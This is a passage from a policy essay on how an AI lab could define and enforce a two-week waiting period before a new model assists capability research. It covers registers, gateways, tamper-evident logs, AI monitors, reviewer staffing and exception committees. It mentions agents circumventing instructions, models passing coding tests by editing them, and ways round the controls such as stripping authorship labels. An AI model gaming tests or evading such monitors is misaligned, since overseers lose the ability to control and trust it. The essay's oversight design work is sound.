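This would probably work well for much alignment research and badly for security. If a lab publishes a patch before installing it everywhere, attackers learn about the vulnerability. Publishing a full account of how testers got a model to explain a biological weapon would be worse. The redactions that AI Futures would allow help, since auditors would still see the full records, but someone would still have to judge the most sensitive work. Delay is also a problem, because if a paper appears four months after a 14-day wait, the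 lab has had a four-month head start on its own findings.

AI Futures also describes a version without publication, which it considers competitive with its first choice. Auditors would check that the compute goes to safety research. They would then estimate how much the company would gain by putting any capability insights from that research into its frontier models, and the required amount of safety compute would rise or fall accordingly. A blunter option is to ban safety research outside the published allocation, so that unpublished research counts as capability research by default. A waiting period could use the same default, but this would bar the new model from any safety work that has to stay secret.

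### Three tests for doubtful cases

A lab that doesn't want to publish everything needs a way to separate restricted tasks from exempt ones. One way is to ask why the researcher wants the work done. Anthropic's wording amounts to such a purpose test, because it restricts research "aimed at" better capabilities. Amodei's proposed law is closer to an effect test, because "enhance" describes a result. Under an effect test, work would be restricted if it was likely to make a future frontier model more capable, whatever the researcher intended.

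A destination test would restrict work if its output went into anything the lab uses to make later models, such as training code, training data, environments, graders or the clusters that run them. Neither of Amodei's texts uses this test, but a lab can often apply it using its records.

The table applies all three to each of ten tasks that the new model might do during the wait. The verdicts are judgements about a typical version of each task, and no lab appears to have published its own verdicts.

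| Task for the new model | Purpose | Likely effect | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a faster training kernel (a small program that does the chips' arithmetic) | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Write worked mathematics solutions as synthetic training data | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Build a reinforcement learning environment that penalises cheating on coding tasks | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted |
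| Grade a training model's outputs for harmful advice | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted |
| Repair an outage on a training cluster | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted |
| Test whether a model can help make a biological weapon | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Build an interpretability tool, which shows what happens inside a network | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Write code for a customer product | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
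| Summarise the literature for a capability researcher | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write a security patch for training software | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted |

The tests give the same result for only four tasks. Even the kernel is a less obvious case than it looks, because Amodei lists making chip operations more efficient among the "mundane and unremarkable" things labs have long used AI for. That history is a poor reason to exempt the work, because cheaper training lets a lab train more, even if an engineer could honestly say that the aim is to cut the electricity bill.

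Product code can also count as restricted work. If the product is a coding assistant that the lab's own researchers use, improving it for customers also improves the lab's research tools. The tasks in a dangerous-capability test would often make good training material, especially if the test measures skill at AI research, so the test is harmless under all three headings only while its tasks stay out of the training data.

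The **purpose** test gives the wrong answer on the environment. The researcher wants a more honest model and will probably get one, but the model will also be better at coding. That improvement doesn't count under the test because the researcher didn't intend it. The test also works badly for the cluster outage. The engineer only wants to get the chips running again, which nobody would call research. Yet the repair puts a training run back on schedule sooner than people could have done alone.

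**Effect** comes closest to what a limit is meant to control, but someone has to predict it before the work starts. No one can do that for the interpretability tool, because a tool for detecting deception might also help someone find and fix the cause of a model's arithmetic mistakes. Small effects also add up. One literature summary may save a researcher only an hour, but a thousand such summaries save 25 working weeks, and a threshold for each task would let all of them through.

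The **destination** test misses ideas. The literature summary goes into somebody's notes and no file enters the training system, yet a good idea from it could be more valuable than the kernel. The test also restricts a security patch that does nothing for capability.

It identifies a problem with the grading task that the purpose and effect tests miss. Grading answers for harmful advice probably won't make the next model more capable, but it lets the newest model, which people have barely had time to examine, influence how its successor behaves. One reason for a limit is to catch a model's faults before they spread to the next one, and they can spread even if the researcher meant well and capability stayed the same.

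### Combining the tests

A sensible lab would start with the work's destination, restricting by default anything that feeds into the making of later models. It would then consider purpose, so that it also restricts work that leaves no trace in the training systems, such as a literature summary for a capability researcher. Likely effect would help the lab decide which exceptions are safe to grant.

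Security patches should be exempt if a person reviews each one and it contains only the fix. Rewriting the surrounding code to run faster would be a separate task. The environment and the grading task would stay restricted, even though both are alignment work. This exemption is narrower than Anthropic's because it covers work that studies or protects existing models, but not work that shapes the next one. Of the ten tasks, the dangerous-capability test, the interpretability tool, the product code and the patch would go ahead.

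Doubtful cases should normally count as restricted, though this may seem harsh on alignment researchers. Wrongly permitting a use of the new model could put its mistakes into its successor, where they would be harder to find. If the lab restricts a use unnecessarily, researchers still have the previous model, which can grade answers and help build environments. For those tasks, they would go without the new model's improvements for two weeks.

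Tests and interpretability work on the new model are an exception, because an older model can't be studied in its place. Security is a partial exception. Anthropic says it recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and a stronger model may well find flaws that an older one missed. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make the default more burdensome and give the lab reason to grant more exceptions.

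### Derived models and earlier outputs

Labs rarely have just one version of a model. They compress it to run on fewer chips, adjust it for particular jobs, and use its answers to train smaller models (distillation). If the rule restricts a model by name, labs could get around it by using one of these derived models. The simple remedy is to apply a model's restriction to every model derived from it, and to start a new restriction period whenever a derived model is trained further to raise its capability.

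Whether a lab could distil a new model into a smaller one depends on the word "frontier". Anthropic's text concerns "future AI models", so using a new model to train a small one would be restricted if the aim was to make the small one more capable. Amodei's legal version concerns "future frontier AI models". Under that wording, a lab could distil the new model into a small, cheap one straight away, because the small one isn't at the frontier. It could then use the small model for research, since a rule about much more capable frontier models wouldn't cover that either. The lab would lose some capability but would get much of the new model's help without waiting.

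A promise not to apply a model to research doesn't cover text the model has already written. A lab could have an unfinished copy generate a large amount of training data, then start the waiting period and train on that data throughout it. If the restriction begins with the first usable copy, it should also cover that copy's outputs.

The lab should exempt AI outputs from before it adopted the rule, except anything that a covered model produced in the weeks just before the rule took effect. By then, AI-written code would be throughout the codebase. Nobody could trace and remove it all, and trying would achieve little, since older models would have written most of it.

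Exempt work during the wait also produces outputs that restricted work could use. The new model might write thousands of attempts to trick a safety filter, which the safety team keeps on a shared drive. If the pretraining team copies them into its training data on day 9, the new model is helping to build the next one, even though every request to it was legitimate. The restriction therefore has to cover the outputs too until the wait ends. The right rule for day 15 is less clear. Releasing all the outputs at once is simple, but it rewards a lab for stockpiling "safety" data during the wait. A lab could require a fresh decision before it trains on any large set of such data.

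### What to put in writing

A scope rule should be short enough for a busy engineer to read and specific enough to settle most cases without a meeting. At a minimum it should contain:

- **Covered models.** The tests and the margin that decide whether a model counts, a presumption that new models are covered until they have taken those tests, and a list of the models now under restriction, with their derived versions.
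- **Dates.** When the restriction began for each model, when it ends, and which kinds of update start it again.
- **Use.** A definition that includes agents, automatic services and outputs that one team passes to another, with separate provision for tests in which the model is the subject.
- **Restricted destinations.** The actual code repositories, datasets, environments, graders and clusters, by name, plus research advice to people who plan or design later models.
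- **Exempt tasks.** A list of tasks, such as testing the new model for dangerous capabilities, in place of broad words like "safety". Each entry should state where the outputs may go.
- **Earlier outputs.** A cut-off date, and the treatment of data that covered models produced before it or under an exemption.
- **A default.** Tasks that appear nowhere in the rule are restricted until the person with authority over doubtful cases decides otherwise.
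- **Worked examples.** The ten tasks above would do for a start. The lab should add each hard case as it comes up, with the decision and the reason, and date every version so that staff and auditors can tell which one applied on a given day.

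## How can research tools enforce the rule?

A lab's tools can block a restricted use before it happens, or record it so that someone can find it afterwards. When the waiting period is short, blocking matters more, because a breach discovered on day 20 has already helped the next model. But software can block only what it can detect, and it can easily identify which model an engineer is calling but not the purpose of the call.

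Suppose a new model finishes training on 1 March, so a 14-day wait runs until 15 March. On 6 March, a researcher on the pretraining team tells a coding agent to speed up a training kernel and leaves it to work overnight. The agent needs a model to write the code, a repository to store it in and chips to test it on. The lab can check the request at each of those points.

Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring systems that they built for other purposes, and ordinary corporate security could supply much of what else is needed to enforce the rule. We can only infer how these parts would work together under a waiting period.

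### The model register

The lab's software needs a record of which models are restricted before it can approve or refuse the agent's request. A database called a model register holds this record. Each entry gives the model's identifier, the model it came from, the date of its first usable copy, the date its last round of training ended, and the uses the lab permits during the wait. The new model's entry would show that it is restricted to permitted uses until 15 March.

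Staff could not keep such a list by hand. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies can continuously fine-tune, combine and copy internal systems, without the separate releases that customers need. A training run that saves a copy every hour for 60 days produces 1,440 copies, and a researcher could use any that were good enough. The training software should therefore add an entry to the list whenever it saves a copy, and give a derived model the same restriction as its parent.

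The register blocks models only if the gateway refuses every model that has no entry. This keeps people from reaching a forgotten or unofficial copy by the normal route. The register can still miss links between related models, such as a small model trained on the new model's answers, if nobody recorded where the training data came from. It also won't include a competitor's model that a researcher opens in a web browser, which matters under an age rule.

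One wrong date in the register could unlock a model everywhere, so a lab should require two people for any change to a date and keep the old value on record. The entry could also link to testers' findings on the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends that labs write a system card before they deploy a model internally and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

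### The model gateway

The agent's request goes to the model gateway, which looks up the new model in the register and then checks the person, the project and the purpose. The researcher works on pretraining, the project is a training kernel, and the purpose is not on the list of exempt tasks, so the gateway blocks access to the new model and sends the job to the previous model. In the morning the researcher has a finished kernel, perhaps a slightly slower one, and little reason to look for a way around the rule.

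The gateway needs the person's identity, the project and the stated purpose. A check on the person alone fails when a researcher splits the week between a capability team and a safety team. A check on the project alone would let a member of a safety project use the new model for anything. Stating the purpose only requires ticking a box, but it makes the person think about the rule, and a false answer gives an investigator something specific to ask about.

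Stix and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for advanced internal systems, with levels of access that depend on need and possibly on security clearance. Kwon and Casper note that labs already restrict customers to interfaces with limited permissions that meter and log what they do, while some employees can change the model's standing instructions or connect it to other tools. A waiting period would therefore apply to staff some of the controls that customers face.

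Anthropic recently delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, so it can presumably block some of its staff from using a model. Blocking one kind of work is harder, because the same people may do both restricted and permitted work.

Agents complicate the check because one agent can call another, which then calls the model. If the gateway receives information about only the last agent in the chain, a kernel job and a safety test can look identical. Each request should identify the person and project that started the chain, and the gateway should block any request to the new model that doesn't. This rules out shared accounts, which make dozens of automatic services appear in the records as a single user.

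The gateway cannot verify that a stated purpose is true, and it cannot detect sessions that bypass it. Engineers who maintain the software that runs the models may be able to load a model onto chips directly, so the lab also has to control the machines.

### Code repositories and training clusters

Suppose the pretraining researcher also belongs to a safety project with access to the new model. The gateway would allow a session on that project, and the session could produce the faster kernel, by mistake or on purpose. But the kernel can't help the next model until someone puts it into the training code.

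During the waiting period, the lab could set its repository to reject anything the new model wrote from the directories that hold training code, environments, graders and training data, except security patches that a person has reviewed. This rule is much easier to automate than one based on why the code was written, because the software has to check only which model wrote it and where it is going.

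Separate clusters offer a similar barrier. The lab could run the new model on one group of machines and capability research on another, and let files pass between them only after a check. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments. Those clusters are meant to make it harder to steal model weights and research secrets, but the same restrictions could keep a new model away from its successor's training code.

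Mathur reports that Anthropic also assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before building them into training. Reviewers at labs that already do this could also ask which models contributed to the advance.

None of this stops a person from reading the new model's advice and typing the code themselves, in which case the repository would record a human author. A permission system can't stop people from carrying ideas between clusters, but it can stop large and frequent transfers, such as a dataset of a million examples or a stream of code from agents that run overnight.

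### Labels on AI-written work

The repository can block the new model's code only if it can identify that code. The headline figure in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* implies that Anthropic has some way of attributing code to Claude. To enforce a waiting period, though, the label must name the exact version of Claude, because the previous version is still allowed to do the same work.

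The coding tool should attach the label automatically, along with a session number that links to the gateway's records. Engineers who add labels from memory will forget, particularly if they have switched between models. Many changes will also have several authors. The new model may draft a function, an older model may tidy it, and a person may rewrite half of it. The simplest rule is to list every model that contributed and apply the strictest restriction that covers any of them. Otherwise, the lab would have to decide how much rewriting it takes before code no longer counts as the new model's.

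A label only records who wrote something. To enforce the rule, the repository has to reject changes with the new model's label, or reject unlabelled changes to protected directories until a person vouches for them. Synthetic training data also needs labels, at least one for each batch, because a finished dataset may mix text from dozens of models. Without labels, nobody could find the new model's text on day 15, when the lab has to decide whether to train on it.

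A label is good evidence that a particular model wrote a piece of text. But copying text from one window to another can remove the label, so unlabeled text may still have been written by a model.

### Compute accounting

The agent also has to test its kernel on chips, so it submits a job to the scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run on which machines. The scheduler can require a project code, count the job against that project's budget and stop it when the budget runs out. A capability project would have no budget for running the new model until 15 March.

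Clymer and colleagues suggest limiting the compute available to experiments as one tool against misuse by internal agents. Such a limit can stop an unapproved job, whereas a lab that only tracks compute use would discover the job later.

Compute accounting is a strong control on synthetic data and large experiments, but almost useless against small pieces of clever code. Testing a kernel might take eight chips for ten minutes, or 1.3 chip-hours, which would go unnoticed in the accounts of a safety project that uses 200 chip-hours a day. If the same project started to generate training data and its daily use rose to 5,000 chip-hours, anyone who looked at the figures would notice.

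Anthropic has shown that a lab can sort its compute by purpose, at least roughly. In one week in July 2026, about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only the compute behind AI-driven research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls both estimates conservative. These estimates cover a single past week, but to enforce a rule, a lab would have to categorize every job before it ran. It would also need one consistent way of counting, because the share doubled when Anthropic changed which compute it counted.

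### Logs

By the morning of 7 March, several systems have records of the kernel request. The gateway has recorded who asked for which model, the stated purpose and the refusal. The repository has recorded the change and its label, and the scheduler has recorded the chips. The lab can use these logs to reconstruct what happened, though they don't block anything.

They are worth little if the people or agents under review can edit them. A separate team should run the log system, which should accept new entries and never allow anyone to change old ones. A lab can make tampering visible by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a formula calculates from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint:

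*fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)*

Here *H* is a cryptographic hash function, whose output, the fingerprint, changes completely if even one character of the input changes. If someone alters an entry from 6 March, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. Each evening, the team can give the latest fingerprint to someone it doesn't control. If anyone later alters the entries it covers, the recomputed fingerprint won't match that copy.

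This method proves that nobody has changed the record, but not that the record was complete. The lab can look for gaps by comparing logs from separate systems. If the scheduler shows that the new model ran for 1,000 chip-hours but the sessions in the gateway's log account for only 900, someone has to explain the other 100. The lab should also make sure that a setting that turns off a block for testing or repairs cannot also turn off the log.

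### Monitors that read the work

The controls above all rely on facts about a session, such as the project it belongs to. An AI monitor can read the session itself, which helps when an approved safety project drifts into capability work. OpenAI and Anthropic both run monitors on their internal agents, but they use them to catch unsafe behaviour, not to enforce a limit on research.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows everything an agent does in a session. Many older controls judge one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is circumventing a user's instruction or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

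OpenAI built the monitor after pausing internal access to a long-running model because of its unwanted behaviour. It then replayed a small set of earlier sessions with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. This result is encouraging, but the test used problems OpenAI already knew about. The company deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. It plans to test models over longer sessions, improve monitoring that can intervene and give users a clearer view of what their agents do.

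For a waiting period, this design would need one change: when an agent does restricted research, someone outside the project, not the user, should decide whether the session may continue. The user is the right person to ask when an agent does something they didn't want, but they may have asked for the restricted research.

Requiring researchers to approve each step would not help much either. In an Anthropic study of its coding tool Claude Code, summarised by CFA UK, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40%, although they interrupted the agent more often.

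Anthropic's system has two layers. Mint reports that an online monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. An offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards and sends about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. These figures cover Anthropic's most-used internal platform, where roughly 30,000 agents are at work at any one time.

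They show that checking every action is practical at a very large scale, but not how many restricted sessions such a monitor would catch. Some could be missed because research that breaks a waiting period can look like good engineering. Writing a faster kernel, for example, does no harm and breaks no security rule.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to sorting research, though it measures how much of the work AI does. According to Mint, the company applied a scale from Epoch AI to Slack messages and other work records. The scale runs from level 0, where AI has no part in the work, to level 5, where no human is involved. At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. Anthropic calls level 4 "leads".

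The levels measure how much of the work AI did, but not which model did it or what the work was for. The new model would break the rule if it wrote a kernel at level 3 on 6 March, but a year-old model could lead an entire capability project at level 4 without breaking it. A lab could add the model's version from its logs and use a classifier to label the work's purpose. The classifier should be a different model from the restricted one, to keep the restricted model from classifying its own sessions.

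### How many people would it take to review the flags?

Labs would still need blocking even if a classifier read every session, because the classifier would miss some restricted sessions and its flags would take many hours to review. Suppose, for illustration, that staff and agents run 100,000 sessions a day on the new model, and 0.5% of them, or 500, are restricted. The classifier catches 90% of those, which is 450, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,500, which is 995. Reviewers receive 1,445 flags a day, and fewer than a third are correct. At ten minutes per flag, the review takes about 241 hours, which is a day's work for about 30 people working eight hours each.

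Although the classifier in this example is fairly good, it produces more than two false alarms for every correct one because restricted sessions are rare. It also misses 50 restricted sessions a day, or 700 over a 14-day wait. More reviewers would not catch these, because nobody reviews the sessions that the classifier passes.

Restricted sessions would not be spread evenly across the company, however. Suppose they are distributed like this, with the classifier equally accurate everywhere:

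| Group | Sessions a day | Restricted | Flags | Correct flags | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that build models | 10,000 | 400 | 456 | 360 | 9.5 |
| Approved safety and security projects | 5,000 | 80 | 121 | 72 | 2.5 |
| Everyone else | 85,000 | 20 | 868 | 18 | 18.1 |

Reviewers would spend 60% of their time on people in sales, product and other departments, where one flag in 48 is correct, but the teams that build models would account for 80% of the restricted sessions.

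The gateway should therefore block the new model by default for teams that build models. That stops all 400 of their restricted sessions, including the 40 that the classifier would have missed, and needs reviewers only for exception requests. However, 9,600 legitimate sessions a day would have to use the older model. That seems acceptable for a two-week wait, because those teams still have a capable model for nearly everything they do.

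For the third group, the lab can rely mainly on permissions. A salesperson doesn't need to change training code or start jobs on a training cluster, and without that access a restricted session can do little damage. Reviewers could check one in ten flags from this group, which would take about two people.

That leaves the safety and security projects, where the lab cannot block the new model without losing the benefit of the exemption. People should review every flag there. The estimate of 2.5 reviewers is probably too low, because the classifier would make more mistakes on safety research, which resembles capability research more than sales work does. If it wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate sessions in that group, the lab would need about 12 reviewers who understand the research.

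Human reviewers are scarce. Code review by people has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic's offline monitor flags 100,000 transcripts a week, and spending ten minutes on each would require more than 400 full-time reviewers. The company instead uses a second round of automated review to narrow these to 50, which one person could review in about a day. A lab that used this approach to enforce a waiting period would have to test how many real breaches the second round wrongly dismisses.

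### Privacy, delay and emergency access

A log of everything staff ask a model will contain unpublished ideas, personal messages and perhaps complaints about managers. If employees think colleagues browse these records, some will avoid the official tools, and the lab will know less than before. The lab can reduce this problem by storing basic facts, such as the model, project and time, separately from the text. A classifier can read the text first and show reviewers only the passages it flags. The lab should also log every time a reviewer opens a session, and delete the text after a fixed period.

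Anthropic used a privacy-preserving method to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, which shows that a company can sort sessions in bulk while protecting the people in them. But that study produced statistics about groups, and enforcement eventually requires a person to look at what one named colleague did. The lab should tell staff in advance when that can happen.

Automatic checks cause little delay if they take seconds, as those by Anthropic's online monitor usually do. Waiting for a person takes longer. If the monitor pauses a legitimate safety test on Friday evening and nobody looks at it until Monday, the safety team loses more than two of the 14 days it has with the new model before capability researchers get it too. A lab could limit each review to two hours, with staff on call at weekends. If nobody answers in time, the work should stay off the new model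 and continue on the older one where possible. Likewise, if the gateway cannot reach the register, it should block restricted models and keep older ones available.

Some **emergencies** need a response in less than two hours. For example, an attacker may break into the lab's systems overnight, and the new model may be the only one able to find out how. Labs could prepare for this with what security engineers call break-glass access, a quick way past the normal checks that can't be used secretly. Two people on call could open it for a few hours, for one named task. The system would keep logging and immediately alert whoever oversees the rule, and someone outside the team would review the session the next working day. Any code the model wrote, except the fix itself, would stay out of the training systems.

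The lab should define an emergency narrowly, as an attack, a leak or a failure that could hurt people. A slow training run doesn't count, even if the team running it considers it urgent. The lab should also count how often people use the emergency route. One use during a 14-day wait is plausible, but 20 would mean that either the ordinary exemptions are too narrow or people are using the emergency route to avoid the rule.

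## Who in the lab decides?

People have to make the decisions that the gateway, the register and the logs carry out. Under a 14-day wait, someone has to decide which new models the rule covers, when the wait starts for each, and how to treat borderline tasks, such as building an environment that makes a model both more honest and better at coding. Teams will ask for exceptions and some will break the rule, so the lab needs people to decide each request and judge each breach. Eventually, someone will also propose changing the rule itself.

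Even deciding what the rule covers can be hard. In November 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether it had reached the threshold in its safety policy at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents the company issued a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. In a stock-market filing dated 10 November, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the whole company's research. A waiting period requires a finding for each model, so staff could not use a company-wide finding to decide which entry in the register to lock.

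### Why the head of research should not decide alone

The person who runs capability research is often the best judge of whether a new model is a real advance, but also has the most to lose if an exception to the waiting period is refused. If an exception lets the next training run start a week early, the research team gains a week, while everyone shares the risk that a fault passes into the next model. A research lead acting in good faith can still misjudge this, for example by granting forty exceptions that each look harmless but together eliminate the waiting period.

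Anthropic has given its main safety post to senior technical executives. In October 2024, it named Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out its safety policy. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer. A good argument for this choice is that a co-founder like Kaplan can stop a project that a junior compliance officer could not. But if the company's most important training run needed an exception, a chief science officer would probably be ruling on research he helps to direct. It would be better for research leads to give evidence and for other people to vote.

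### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the responsible scaling officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments. The officer also interprets the policy and receives reports of possible violations. If Anthropic gave the officer the same role for its 14-day wait, one person would interpret the rule, grant exceptions and look into breaches.

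The officer shares the biggest decisions with the chief executive. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the two of them make the final decision on whether the report's assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created so that people with no financial stake in the company would have a say in choosing its directors.

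The board and the Trust normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an exception in which both must approve the report if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The current text requires their approval only if that argument plays a "major role".

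The Trust has gained some influence since then. From April 2026, it could demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needed its approval to choose the reviewers. These powers help the Trust learn about a bad decision but don't let it reverse one. The board can go further because it can dismiss the chief executive. Before the Trust gained its new powers, one commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that the board could do so in the public interest and win in court, since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The same commenter doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

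A waiting period applies inside the company, so it matters whether these bodies look at models before release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that rules written for release may miss the risks of internal use. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

Anthropic's policy covers some internal models. Its Risk Reports must include any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did, and at a minimum any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the review before internal deployment. But once Anthropic decides that an internal model poses such risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. A 14-day wait that began on the same day would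 end 16 days before that deadline.

The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. This is a stronger check than the one on single decisions, but it hasn't kept the text stable. Anthropic revised the policy four times between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and two of the revisions changed the definition of the automated research threshold. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the veto points for executives, the board and the Trust among the few commitments that matter, but concludes that the policy depends on trusting Anthropic because the company can change it at any time.

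Any change that loosens the rule should apply only to models that finish training after the lab publishes the change. Otherwise, a lab could shorten the waiting period for a model already in it, which would defeat the period's purpose. Frequent revision may still be sensible, because the technology is changing quickly.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own safety leaders reviews evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports. In September 2024, OpenAI made Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chair of the committee and said the committee could delay a release over safety concerns.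 The framework also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the capability frontier.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 names three councils that may approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google compliance council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework does not explain how the councils vote or who can overrule them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a council could resist a determined executive.

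These documents may have changed since, but the structures they describe were all built for a few large decisions a year about whether a model is safe enough. A waiting period would instead produce many small requests in two weeks, often from people in a hurry.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and insurers commonly divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement risk managers call the three lines of defence. The people who do the work also manage its risks. A risk or compliance department sets limits and monitors whether people keep to them. Internal auditors, who report to the board, check whether the first two groups do what they claim.

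Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, applied the three lines of defense model to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*. He argues that it could reveal risks that nobody covers because each team assumes another is responsible, make risk management more effective, and help the board oversee executives. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, he argues for internal auditors in particular, because a board otherwise depends on executives' own account of how well they are managing risk.

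In a lab under a waiting period, the research teams would be the first line of defense. They would label their projects honestly and ask before using the new model for a task that might be restricted. The second line would be a small compliance office, whose manager does not report to the head of research. It would keep the register, set permissions, answer questions and follow up on flagged sessions. The third line would be auditors, who might pick 50 sessions from each waiting period, compare the stated purpose of each with what the model did, and report the results to the board.

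Anthropic has parts of this already. It promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy and, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures. A year is too long between outside reviews, because a lab with a one-month loop would get through about eight generations in that time, even with a 14-day wait in each. Auditors should examine every wait soon after it ends.

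Dividing the work this way does not guarantee good judgement. Many banks had three lines of defence before the financial crisis of 2008 and still took disastrous risks. Compliance staff often know less about the business than the people they monitor, and the gap could be wider at an AI lab, where few people fully understand a frontier training run. The rule office would need some experienced engineers, and the lab would have to make that job attractive to people who could be building models.

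### A committee for exceptions

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, covers the choices a company faces in setting up such a board, including its responsibilities, members, decision procedure and resources. It does not recommend a single design. The design below combines ideas from the paper, Anthropic's policy and the rules for medical research, and no lab is known to use it.

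| Decision | Who decides | Who can overrule | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is covered, and its dates | Head of the rule office, with a second signature | Exceptions committee | None; the model is covered until they decide |
| Doubtful task | Rule office | Exceptions committee | Two hours |
| Exception | Exceptions committee | Non-executive directors, on appeal | One working day |
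| How serious a breach was | Exceptions committee, without anyone involved in it | Non-executive directors | Five working days |
| Change to the rule | Full board | Nobody inside the lab | None; looser terms apply only to later models |

The committee has five voting members: the head of the rule office, an alignment researcher, a security engineer, a training engineer who has no part in the next model, and someone from outside the company. Each has a deputy. Research leads attend when the committee needs their evidence, but don't vote.

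**Quorum and veto.** Three members can make a decision if one of them is the outsider or the outsider's deputy. An exception needs a majority. The alignment researcher and the security engineer can each veto an exception, because either may see a danger that the others miss. Nobody can force an exception through.

**Conflicts of interest.** A member steps aside if the request would help their own project or bonus. Shares are a harder problem because many employees own them. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and its shares briefly fell below the offer price that month, so its staff can now see how the share price moves after each delay. A lab can't exclude every shareholder, but it can keep members' bonuses independent of launch dates. For the outside member, the lab could use Anthropic's standard for reviewers of its Risk Reports, who must have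 no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there.

**Time limits.** If the committee has not answered a request within a working day, the request is denied and the work continues on the older model. A slow committee can then delay research, but its slowness can't let unapproved work go ahead. The rule also gives research leads a reason to want the committee well staffed.

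The committee can record its reasons in half a page, covering the request, what the older model could do instead, each member's vote and any conditions. The rule office adds the decision to the worked examples in the scope rule, so the next team with the same problem may not need to ask. This saves the committee time. At 45 minutes a request, it could hear only about ten in an eight-hour day, even if it did nothing else.

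A researcher whose request fails can appeal to the non-executive directors. A committee member who was outvoted can also appeal, and the exception is then on hold until the directors answer. The chief executive can block an exception that the committee has approved but cannot grant one that it has refused. Anthropic similarly recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry adopt controls on internal use that even a chief executive could not get around, but it does not promise to adopt them alone.

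Every exception should also have an end date that the gateway enforces. In the security plans it published in 2024, Anthropic (2026) proposed giving employees temporary access to model weights, with the fewest permissions possible, after they justified the request in writing and another employee approved it. Exceptions to a waiting period could work the same way.

Breaches need independent judges as much as exceptions do. Looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and had fallen short in a few other ways. Three days is a small part of the three-month interval then required between evaluations, though it would be more than a fifth of a 14-day wait. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. It disclosed this voluntarily, and the decision may have been right, but the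 company had found and judged its own breach before relaxing the requirement.

### One request from filing to decision

Suppose, as before, that a new model is restricted from 1 to 15 March. At 9 a.m. on 4 March, an alignment researcher files a request to use it on an environment that will help train the next model. Models can pass the environment's coding tests by editing the tests, and she wants the new model to find every loophole of this kind and write a corrected environment.

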